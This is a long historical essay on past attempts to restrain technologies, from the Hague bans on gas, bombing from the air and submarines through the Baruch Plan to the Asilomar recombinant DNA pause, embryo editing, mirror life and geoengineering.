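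Britain and France protested that Germany had broken the law. Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth point out that this was technically correct, but Germany had already fired gas shells twice. The gap in the wording therefore gave Germany an excuse for the attack at Ypres but probably did not cause it. A tighter text might not have helped, since the general Hague rules on land warfare already prohibited poison of any kind.

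By spring 1915 neither side could break through the other's trenches, which created pressure to use gas, and nobody yet knew how little it would achieve. German leaders also feared that France would use gas first. False American newspaper reports of a French poison gas shell may have strengthened that fear. Britain responded with its own chlorine within months, and both sides soon fired gas from artillery without pretending to obey the declaration. By 1918 they had fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

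Britain officially counted 180,983 of its soldiers as gassed, of whom at most 6,062 died. Defenders of chemical weapons took Mahan's side and cited such figures to argue that gas was more humane than bullets. Most governments disagreed, and in 1925 they banned the use of gas again in the Geneva Protocol.

### Bombing from the air

The balloon ban of 1899 had a different weakness, which was that it lasted only five years. It expired in September 1905. The states that agreed to it had anticipated that technology would change, so it covered both balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature", as the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching* records.

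By 1907 the Wright brothers had flown an aeroplane. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, progress in flight had made many states, especially the great powers, more cautious about renewing the ban. The second Hague conference renewed it that year until the end of a third conference, which never met, so the ban is formally still in force. But Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not join, and the ban applied only to wars in which every country fighting was a party to it.

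In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya. This did not violate the 1907 Hague ban on aerial bombing, because Italy had not signed it and Turkey had signed without ratifying, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* shows. Germany's airship attacks in 1914 did not violate the Hague bans either, because the 1899 ban had expired and Germany had never joined the 1907 one, although Scharre and Lamberth write that Germany attacked "despite" the prohibitions.

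Germany was a party to the other Hague rule, which prohibited the bombardment "by whatever means" of undefended towns. Diplomats had added those three words in 1907 to cover attacks from the air. A German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège in the first month of the war, missed its target and killed nine civilians. Liège had a ring of forts, so Germany could call it defended. Germany later carried out 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain, and air attacks killed about 1,400 people there.

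Between the wars, governments kept trying to write a better rule on bombing. In 1923 negotiators drafted a code that allowed bombing only of military targets, with looser limits near the front line, but no government formally adopted it. In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the bombing of civilians. When Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked every government at war to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities if its opponents did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw heavily, again arguing that the city had defences. Poland could do little in return, managing only one air attack on Germany, against a factory.

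Germany and Britain treated each other more carefully, because each could retaliate. Hitler initially forbade even attacks on British warships unless Britain attacked first, and Britain avoided targets on land. After German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam in May 1940 (Allied newspapers reported 30,000), Britain began to bomb oil plants, railways and factories in German cities. Its bombers were too inaccurate to hit those targets without hitting the surrounding streets. On 24 August, several German crews got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. The restraint ended when Britain then bombed Berlin and Hitler promised to eradicate British cities.

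Scharre and Lamberth conclude that restraint on bombing cities ended through accident, miscalculation and anger, rather than because either side decided that escalation would benefit it. This explains when the bombing of cities began better than it explains the scale. Britain had spent the interwar years building long-range bombers on the theory that attacks on cities would break civilian morale. Hugh Trenchard, head of the Royal Air Force, claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its physical effect. Because Britain had prepared for such a campaign, it needed much less provocation to begin one.

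The same two governments never used poison gas against each other, even while they bombed each other's cities. The economist Thomas Schelling thought simplicity was part of the reason. Enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking, whereas "some gas" or "only military targets" leaves them to guess what is allowed. Leaders could also keep gas in central stockpiles, while a bomber crew could break a limit on bombing by misreading a map. But Scharre and Lamberth also find that both sides expected gas to bring retaliation without much military advantage, so the comparison can't show how much of the restraint came from the rule's simplicity and how much from the weapon's low value. Fear of retaliation clearly mattered, since Japan did use gas against China, which had none.

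### Submarines

Russia proposed a ban on submarines at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference. Most delegates thought the boats' short range would confine them to coastal defence, where they would mainly help countries that could not afford large navies. The conference voted the ban down. In 1907 a Belgian delegate recalled that most powers had seemed ready to accept the ban if everyone did, but said he no longer saw any sign of that willingness.

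Instead, submarines came under the existing law of war at sea. A warship could attack an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship before seizing it, and could sink the ship only after getting the crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for the crew of the ship it sank.

German submarines mostly obeyed these rules for the first months of the First World War. Britain had begun arming merchant ships in 1913 and had secretly told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In February 1915, after Britain closed the North Sea to trade with Germany, Germany declared that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. The United States proposed limits on submarine attacks, which Germany accepted and Britain refused. In May a German submarine sank the liner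 *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. American protests led Germany to limit its attacks somewhat until January 1917, when it resumed unrestricted attacks and so brought the United States into the war.

The later attempts to control submarines therefore came after the harm, but they show why the earlier one failed. At the Washington naval conference in December 1921, Britain offered to scrap its entire submarine fleet, the largest in the world, if the other powers did the same. Douglas, in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, records why they refused. France, which had just accepted a small quota of battleships, saw submarines as the cheap way for a weaker navy to defend itself. Italy wanted them to protect its sea routes and argued that five navies could not settle the matter for the world. Japan wanted an inexpensive defence for its islands. The United States had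 favoured abolition three years earlier, but its officers now expected to need submarines to hold the Philippines and other Pacific possessions against Japan.

Britain also obviously stood to gain from a ban on submarines. It depended on merchant shipping and had the strongest surface fleet, so it had the most to lose from them. Captain Bemis, an American officer, noted that Britain would naturally be glad to outlaw a weapon that challenged its supremacy.

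The conference then tried to limit the number of submarines. France insisted on 90,000 tons, almost three times what it had. Britain replied that it would accept no limit on the ships that hunted them. That left only rules on how submarines could be used. The conference adopted a treaty, proposed by the American delegate Elihu Root, that barred submarines from attacking merchant shipping and made violations punishable as piracy. France did not ratify it, so it never took effect. The American admiral William Pratt compared the treaty to Prohibition and thought it would have failed anyway, because it forced on most navies something they would not want in wartime.

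In 1930 the naval powers adopted a milder version, which again required submarines to follow the rules for surface ships. If a merchant ship stopped when ordered, a submarine was not allowed to sink it until the passengers and crew were in "a place of safety", and lifeboats on the open sea generally did not qualify. In January 1932 the U.S. Naval Institute published an article explaining that an ordinary submarine could not provide such a place in the open sea and was not safe even for its own crew.

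The UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* lists Britain, the United States, France, Italy and Japan as signing in November 1936. Germany joined later that month and the Soviet Union in February 1937. Measured by participation, it was one of the most successful arms agreements of its time.

On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow the rules. Britain again armed its merchant ships, told them to report submarines by radio, and on 1 October announced that it had ordered them to ram submarines if possible. Within weeks Germany began to allow attacks without warning, and it kept adding exceptions until the rules barely applied. The United States did not try to follow them, and the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

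After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines. The judges did not convict him for attacking armed British merchant ships, but they found that he had violated the 1936 rules in other ways. The judgment, reproduced on the French history site PHDN, held that a commander who could not rescue a merchant crew had to let the ship pass. But every major navy had broken this rule, so the judges did not base Dönitz's sentence on his violations. They cited a British order to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, a strait off Denmark, and American practice in the Pacific.

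### Keeping fission secret

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, realized in 1933 how a nuclear chain reaction might work. If one neutron could break up an atom and release two or more neutrons, those could break up more atoms, and the reaction would multiply. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium, and they published the result within weeks. Whether a bomb was possible depended on how many neutrons each split released. On 2 February 1939 Szilárd, by then in New York, wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie to suggest that they might need to withhold results on this question. In March, experiments by Szilárd and by his colleague Enrico Fermi confirmed that uranium released extra neutrons. Fermi disliked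 secrecy but agreed to delay publication, and leading British physicists were willing to cooperate.

Joliot-Curie did not agree to withhold his team's results. The team had already published evidence in March that fission releases extra neutrons. In early April he replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since the American press had already reported related work. His team then published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission, and the Americans released their papers too. Within days of the French estimate, physicists in Germany wrote to their government about nuclear explosives.

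This attempt had advantages that the diplomats at The Hague lacked. Only a handful of laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and nobody had yet built anything. But withholding results achieved little unless every laboratory did it, and each team expected others to publish the same result soon and take the credit.

Secrecy worked better in 1940, when American scientists and journals began to hold back papers on fission. Fermi's group did not publish its finding that very pure graphite could be used in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and concluded that graphite was unsuitable, so the German programme relied on scarce heavy water. Historians dispute how much this slowed Germany. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working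 on a bomb.

### The Franck Report

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered and the United States was about to test its first atomic bomb. A committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilárd, argued against using the bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed first demonstrating it to representatives of other countries in a desert or on an uninhabited island. They warned that a surprise attack would make the United States lose the trust it needed for an agreement on international control, and that without an agreement an arms race would begin at once. They thought other countries might catch up in three or four years.

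Franck took the report to Washington, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson probably never read it. On 16 June a panel of four senior scientists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

The committee's forecast was more accurate than that of General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project and expected the American monopoly to last as long as twenty years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The scientists still failed to persuade the government, because they were asking it to hold back a weapon it expected to end the war in exchange for an agreement that nobody had yet negotiated.

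### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan came too late to prevent the destruction of a city, since Hiroshima had already been bombed, but it could still have prevented the nuclear arms race. In mid-1946 the United States had about nine bombs and no other country had any. By the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 between them.

The plan grew out of a report that the US official Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, an administrator of public power projects, oversaw in early 1946. Their proposal, analyzed in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, called for a new United Nations authority to own and run every uranium mine, refinery and plant that produced material for bombs. The authority would also conduct its own research, including on weapons, and would license, inspect and supply fuel to national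 power stations. Because no country would own a dangerous plant, none would have to trust another's promise to use one peacefully.

The proposal was radical for its time, according to the analysis, since governments proposed nothing comparable for any other weapon. It found support because many people expected atomic bombs to destroy cities in the next major war and two world wars had discredited ordinary diplomacy. Newly famous atomic scientists campaigned for it. But the analysis concludes that such support can be "tenuous and fleeting", and that secrecy, muddled policymaking and security fears can undermine it.

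Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had appointed to represent the United States, presented the plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to block them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic bombs, destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, and discuss controls later. The Soviet Union objected that the American plan would take away its veto, put its mines and industry under foreign control, and create an authority on which the United States and its friends would probably have a majority. The plan would also have required it to open its territory and give up its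 own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan, so the vote had no effect, and negotiations stalled.

Historians disagree about whether the Baruch Plan ever had a chance. Some put much of the blame on the American terms. Acheson thought Baruch's language on punishment would almost certainly make the plan unacceptable to the Soviets. Barton Bernstein, writing in 1974, argued that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other required. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), emphasizes Stalin's determination to have his own bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan.

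The dispute is partly over which plan to judge. Stalin's order makes it unlikely that he would have accepted Baruch's version or the milder one by Acheson and Lilienthal, which would still have put foreigners in charge of Soviet uranium. But the United States might also have rejected any plan that Stalin would accept. Truman would not give up American bombs until he was sure that nobody else could build them, and no inspection method available in 1946 could have made him sure.

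### What the failures have in common

In most of these cases, governments expected the weapon to matter a great deal, and that expectation influenced them more than what the weapon could do. Germany used gas in 1915 because it might have broken the stalemate, though gas achieved little in the First World War. Governments held it back in the next war partly because they had learned that it would not break a stalemate. Armies have mostly respected the ban on expanding bullets, even though these stop a person more reliably than ordinary bullets, which is why many police forces use them. This complicates the pattern, but a better bullet does not decide a war the way a blockade or an atomic bomb might.

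Most of the failed agreements also restricted how states could use a weapon but let them build it. In an excerpt reprinted by AI Safety Fundamentals, Scharre argues that complete bans have fared better than complicated rules like these. The history of submarines suggests that such rules partly reflect how much states want the weapon. In 1922, four of the five naval powers refused a complete ban because they wanted submarines, so diplomats wrote rules on their use instead. If states accept complete bans mainly on weapons they can do without, those bans will have the better record even if the form of the agreement makes no difference. The Baruch Plan would have removed the bomb from every national arsenal, but it failed before it could be tested.

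Wrong forecasts undermined attempts at restraint. The delegates who rejected a submarine ban in 1899 expected submarines to be used for coastal defence, but submarines later nearly starved Britain. British air planners expected bombing to break civilian morale quickly, and they prepared for the kind of war that restraint was supposed to prevent. The delegates who drafted the gas declaration were thinking of shells and overlooked the possibility of releasing gas from canisters.

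Better foresight would not always have saved an agreement, though. The balloon ban was broad enough to cover aeroplanes, and that breadth became a reason to leave it once aeroplanes could fly. In 1899, when the great powers could barely bomb from the air, all of them except Britain agreed not to do so for five years. By the time they had to decide whether to renew the ban, most of them had begun to see what they would be giving up.

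## Research paused by scientists: recombinant DNA, embryo editing, mirror life and geoengineering

By 1974 molecular biologists had learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to the DNA of another. They worried about what they might create by accident, so that year they asked one another to put off certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows every laboratory did so. Physicists had tried to keep their fission results secret in 1939, but failed because one laboratory in Paris went on publishing.

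### How the biologists came to stop

The worry began with Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who was working with DNA from SV40, a virus that carries tumour genes. Before he published his method in 1972, his colleague Robert Pollack warned him that laboratory workers might be at risk if the tumour genes got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists use in the laboratory and that lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that Pollack was wrong, so he held off, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In January 1973 he organized a meeting on laboratory hazards at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

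By that summer, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. Scientists at the Gordon Conference, a research meeting in New Hampshire, voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). The academy turned to Berg, who met with a small group of colleagues in April 1974.

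Their answer appeared in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974 as a letter with eleven signatures, including those of Cohen and Boyer. In it Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that such bacteria did not already carry;
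- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside a bacterium.

They asked for caution, but not a pause, in joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, and asked for no limits on the rest of the field. Berg later objected to the word "moratorium" for this reason. In the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, he said that nobody could claim every experiment was dangerous.

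The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay or possibly end worthwhile research. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work in the United States, to set up an advisory committee, and the NIH did so that October.

### Asilomar, February 1975

The pause lasted seven months. Berg and his fellow organizers convened 155 people at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end it. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 83 participants from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 journalists. The organizers drafted a statement on the third evening, and the next day the participants argued over it section by section and voted by a show of hands.

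Participants disagreed about how large the risks were. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted scientists to resume their experiments. An overwhelming majority nonetheless agreed that most of the research should resume under safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) is based on the principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment.

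| Estimated risk | Main physical precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth; entry for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Gloves; filters on vacuum lines; lower air pressure inside the room, so that air flows in rather than out |
| High | Airlocks; a change of clothes on entry and a shower on exit; treatment of exhaust air and waste |

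The participants put even more weight on biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Biologists at the meeting realized that they could breed such strains, which might make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. This made agreement much easier, because they could accept a strict rule and still expect to do the research.

The participants agreed to keep deferring experiments with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. They expected to revise the whole scheme and thought many of the hazards might turn out to be smaller than they feared.

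### The American guidelines

The NIH turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines, which its director, Donald Fredrickson, released on 23 June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

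The guidelines were not legally binding, but the NIH could withdraw money from scientists who ignored them, and other federal agencies soon imposed them on the researchers they funded. Most companies chose to comply. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none became law. Some would have halted it entirely pending a risk assessment. Fredrickson preferred guidelines partly because he could change them quickly, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

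Compliance with the NIH's recombinant DNA rules was good but imperfect. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with approved bacterial DNA.

Fredrickson and his successors used their freedom to relax the rules. Johnson lists the steps:

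- December 1978: a revised version, after scientists found the original unnecessarily restrictive.
- January 1980: weaker containment for many experiments with K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of the studies used.
- November 1980: weaker containment for work with other organisms.
- July 1981: an exemption from the guidelines for research with K-12.

In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped to start the pause, and Allen Campbell proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. The NIH's committee rejected this in February 1982, voting 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

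### Was anything prevented?

Asilomar clearly met the definition of pre-emptive restraint, because nobody had traced an injury to recombinant DNA when the pause began. Scientists also gave up experiments they badly wanted to do, which distinguishes the case from the bans on weapons that no army wanted. Berg had stopped his own most promising work before anyone else asked for a pause.

It is unclear whether the restraint prevented any harm. The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of research did not accidentally produce a new epidemic pathogen. That could mean that the containment worked or that the danger never existed. Most experiments no longer required containment after 1981, which offers a rough test. If containment had been preventing a disaster, some sign of trouble should have appeared after that change, but none did. The risk from ordinary work with K-12 was therefore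 most likely tiny from the start. The test provides little evidence about experiments with dangerous pathogens, because those stayed under tight control.

The pause also covered only accidents. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Biological weapons were not on the agenda because a treaty had apparently dealt with them. For the same reason, the NIH committee declined in June 1982 to add a prohibition on using recombinant DNA for biological warfare.

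Several conditions made the pause unusually easy to organize. The field was small, the leading researchers knew one another, and most of the Americans depended on a single funder. A pause of a few months would do little harm to their work if everybody observed it. Lawyers at the meeting also told them how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped, and Cobb thinks they accepted their own rules mainly because they expected the federal government to impose worse ones.

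There was still little commercial interest in the field, but more than most of the scientists knew. A few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb writes that if this had come out, the scientists' offer to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

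### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025 some 300 people met at Asilomar to discuss what biotechnology needed. About a fifth were young researchers, and some participants came from China and the global South. None of these groups had been represented in 1975. The meeting covered five themes, including biological weapons, artificial intelligence and synthetic cells. No single question dominated, so the organizers gave up on a joint statement. Participants instead wrote 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of 10% of attendees to be included.

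Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) finds an entreaty weaker than the promise scientists made in 1975. They promised to restrict their own work, and the NIH could turn that promise into rules. An entreaty asks others to act without committing its supporters to anything, so regulators have no promise to turn into rules.

The contrast is real but slightly overstated. The 1974 letter was also partly a request, and within three months the NIH set up the committee it asked for. The 1975 organizers had a single text backed by a large majority, which the 2025 organizers lacked. The 1975 organizers got it by asking a much narrower question of a much more uniform group.

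Others doubt that the original meeting deserves its reputation. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that such self-regulation protects scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually breeds distrust among the public, who had no part in it. Michigan Public (2025) also reported the view that genetic tools are now so cheap and widespread that a similar meeting is hard to imagine. The request that worked in 1974 went to a few dozen laboratories, but today it would have to reach thousands and would fail if even one had a strong enough reason to refuse.

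### Heritable embryo editing

In 2012 researchers turned CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, into a cheap and fairly precise tool for changing genes. Doctors can use such tools to treat a patient's own cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. A change made to an early embryo reaches nearly every cell of the child, including eggs or sperm, so later generations may inherit it.

Gene editing immediately drew comparisons with Asilomar. In 2015 one of the few non-scientists who had attended the conference offered it as a precedent for international limits on gene editing, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing*. That spring, Berg and Baltimore joined other scientists in discouraging any attempt to use heritable editing in patients. In December, Baltimore chaired an international summit in Washington convened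 by the American, British and Chinese academies.

The organizers concluded that it would be "irresponsible" to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. They supported laboratory research on embryos, as long as nobody used those embryos for a pregnancy.

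No funder comparable to the NIH backed the statement, and it set no deadline or procedure for deciding when its conditions had been met. It lasted three years, until He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable *CCR5*, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The medical case was poor, since doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection, and his own data suggested that he had not reproduced the natural protective mutation. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but had not made them public.

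A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. In 2019 eighteen scientists, including Berg, called for a formal, fixed-term moratorium during which governments would promise not to permit heritable editing, but others, including Baltimore, thought a moratorium too rigid. The organizers of the third summit, held in London in 2023, still judged heritable editing unacceptable, and in 2025 three professional bodies in gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year halt.

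At the start of 2026, heritable editing was therefore illegal in most countries, as Cobb notes, and no major scientific body had approved it. In the United States, a clause that Congress has attached to the budget since 2015 stops regulators from considering applications for trials. But the consensus now faces commercial pressure. In 2025 investors put about $30 million into Preventive, an American company that is studying whether heritable editing can be made safe and says it will not proceed until the technique is safe.

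Embryo editing is hard to classify as a success or a failure. Scientists acted in time, issuing the 2015 statement before any edited child was born. One man then ignored it, which was a failure of compliance even though nobody has publicly shown that the children were harmed. Condemnation was nearly universal, China punished him, and by late 2025 nobody had confirmed another such birth. The restraint did not prevent the first violation, but it was strong enough to discourage imitators, at least while there was little money to be made. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering only as a plausible case of resisted temptation that its researchers have not investigated.

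### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands, but natural life uses almost exclusively one form of each. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly. Nobody has made mirror life, which would be a whole organism, most likely a bacterium, built entirely from these reversed molecules.

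A group of scientists who examined the risks of mirror bacteria concluded that they could be dangerous. For decades, these scientists and the few others who had thought about it had assumed that such bacteria would hardly interact with ordinary life and so would be harmless. Immune systems and natural predators recognize bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium that got loose. People, animals and plants could all be vulnerable, and most antibiotics would not work.

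In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries, including China, India, Brazil and the United States, published this analysis in *Science* with a long technical report. They asked that nobody create mirror organisms unless "compelling evidence" emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). They also asked funders not to support such work. The group included immunologists such as Ruslan Medzhitov of Yale, who told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed".

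"Confronting risks of mirror life" (2024) goes further than Berg's group, which wanted a pause only until somebody had assessed the risk. The paper calls for a halt with no end date and puts the burden of proof on anyone who would lift it. The earlier pause ended when biologists at Asilomar agreed to go ahead with weakened bacteria. The 2024 paper opposes making mirror bacteria even with built-in safeguards, because a single failure might be irreversible.

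Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota said that virtually everyone in the small community interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to, according to a news report reproduced in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that several scientists who now oppose mirror bacteria had previously been trying to build them.

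Institutions have moved more slowly:

- Funders: several in the United States have confirmed that they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, while Britain's main public funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports.
- Academies and institutes: nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and many of them felt that self-regulation would not be enough. The US National Academies and the University of Manchester also held meetings or talks.
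- UN bodies: the World Health Organization published its explanation of the risks in February 2026 and is following the science. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for a global forum that would define red lines well before anyone can build a mirror organism.

These steps are advice, funding decisions and discussion, and none of them binds a government or a private laboratory. According to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), the fund that supports the debate was planning further meetings that summer with African science academies, the National University of Singapore and an American commission on biodefence. People also disagree about what to forbid. Some scientists would ban certain steps towards a mirror organism as well as the organism itself. At a 2026 panel, Gérard Escher of the Geneva foundation GESDA argued for a few narrow red lines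 instead of sweeping global frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

There may be time to settle this. WHO puts the capability at least a decade away. Adamala and her colleagues thought a decade might be enough, given sufficient money and people, while *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an online essay from the week of the announcement, expected it to take decades at the existing level of funding. These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because they assume different levels of effort. If progress depends on funding, funders can directly lengthen the delay by not supporting the work, though cheaper tools would gradually undo this.

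The warning about mirror life came much earlier in the technology's development than the other three, and heeding it required the least sacrifice. WHO sees few benefits in mirror bacteria beyond satisfying curiosity, since chemists could probably make enough of the useful mirror molecules without them. The scientists who called for the 1974 pause gave up valuable experiments, whereas a handful of mirror-life researchers gave up an ambitious goal but kept most of the practical applications. Scientists' near-unanimity against creating mirror life is therefore good evidence that they will abandon a dangerous project with little to offer, but much weaker evidence that they would abandon a very profitable one.

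### Solar geoengineering

The most discussed method of solar geoengineering is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, where they would reflect a little sunlight and cool the Earth. No country has tried it, although AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

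Unlike the recombinant DNA pause, restraint on geoengineering came mostly from people who did not want to do the research. Until 2006 climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, wrote in favour of studying it, and by 2009 they were publishing over 50 a year. Heninger counts two attempts to run outdoor experiments with stratospheric particles between 2010 and 2023, but neither experiment took place.

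Engineers on the British project, SPICE, planned to spray water from a balloon about a kilometre up. They cancelled the test in 2012 amid arguments about governance and about a patent application by people connected with the project. The American project, Harvard University's SCoPEx, planned to test its equipment over northern Sweden in 2021 but called off the flight after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people there. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

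Heninger attributes the lack of experiments to climate scientists and environmental organizations. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, and they write the international assessments that government funders rely on, so money is scarce. When somebody proposes an experiment, environmental organizations campaign against it, often with Indigenous groups. In Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), Katharine Ricke, who studies geoengineering, called their anxiety about what such experiments "will lead to next and next and next" well founded.

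Governments will not deploy the technology without evidence that it is safe, but opponents block the experiments that might provide that evidence, partly because nobody has shown that it is safe.

Formal rules have played a smaller part. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, asked governments not to allow geoengineering that might affect biodiversity without an adequate scientific basis and proper consideration of the risks. They exempted small studies in controlled settings. The decision is soft law, meaning that governments endorsed it but it is not legally binding and cannot be enforced. The United States has never joined the convention.

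Individual countries may have had only a weak incentive to deploy geoengineering, because its trillions of dollars in benefits would be spread across the whole world. Heninger estimates the net gain to any one large country at about $10 billion a year, a hundredth or less of the global figure. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, written by a colleague of Heninger's and drawing on his work, treats this uncertainty about who would profit as the biggest reason to doubt that the case shows strong resistance. It also finds the lack of deployment so far unsurprising, because geoengineering would act within months or years and the costs of warming are not yet very high. The lack of research is harder to explain this way, since research is cheap and the knowledge would be useful later.

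It is also not obvious that the restraint has been good. Heninger thinks the dangers of geoengineering are much smaller than those of unchecked warming. If so, opponents have delayed something that could save lives. But *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that more than 40 experts warned in September 2025 that geoengineering was extremely unlikely to work and likely to have dangerous consequences. Unlike with blinding lasers, counting this case as a success requires taking a position on that dispute.

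The restraint has weakened since Heninger wrote. In 2025 a British government research agency committed about £57 million to geoengineering research, including small outdoor experiments. Private companies have moved faster. In 2022 the founders of an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying a little sulphur dioxide from Mexico without asking permission, and began selling "cooling credits". The quantities were far too small to affect the climate, but the Mexican government responded in January 2023 by saying it would prohibit such experiments. Stardust, a company founded by Israeli scientists, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles that it hopes to sell to governments. Scientific disapproval held this research back largely by keeping public money away from it, which does not stop companies that have private investors.

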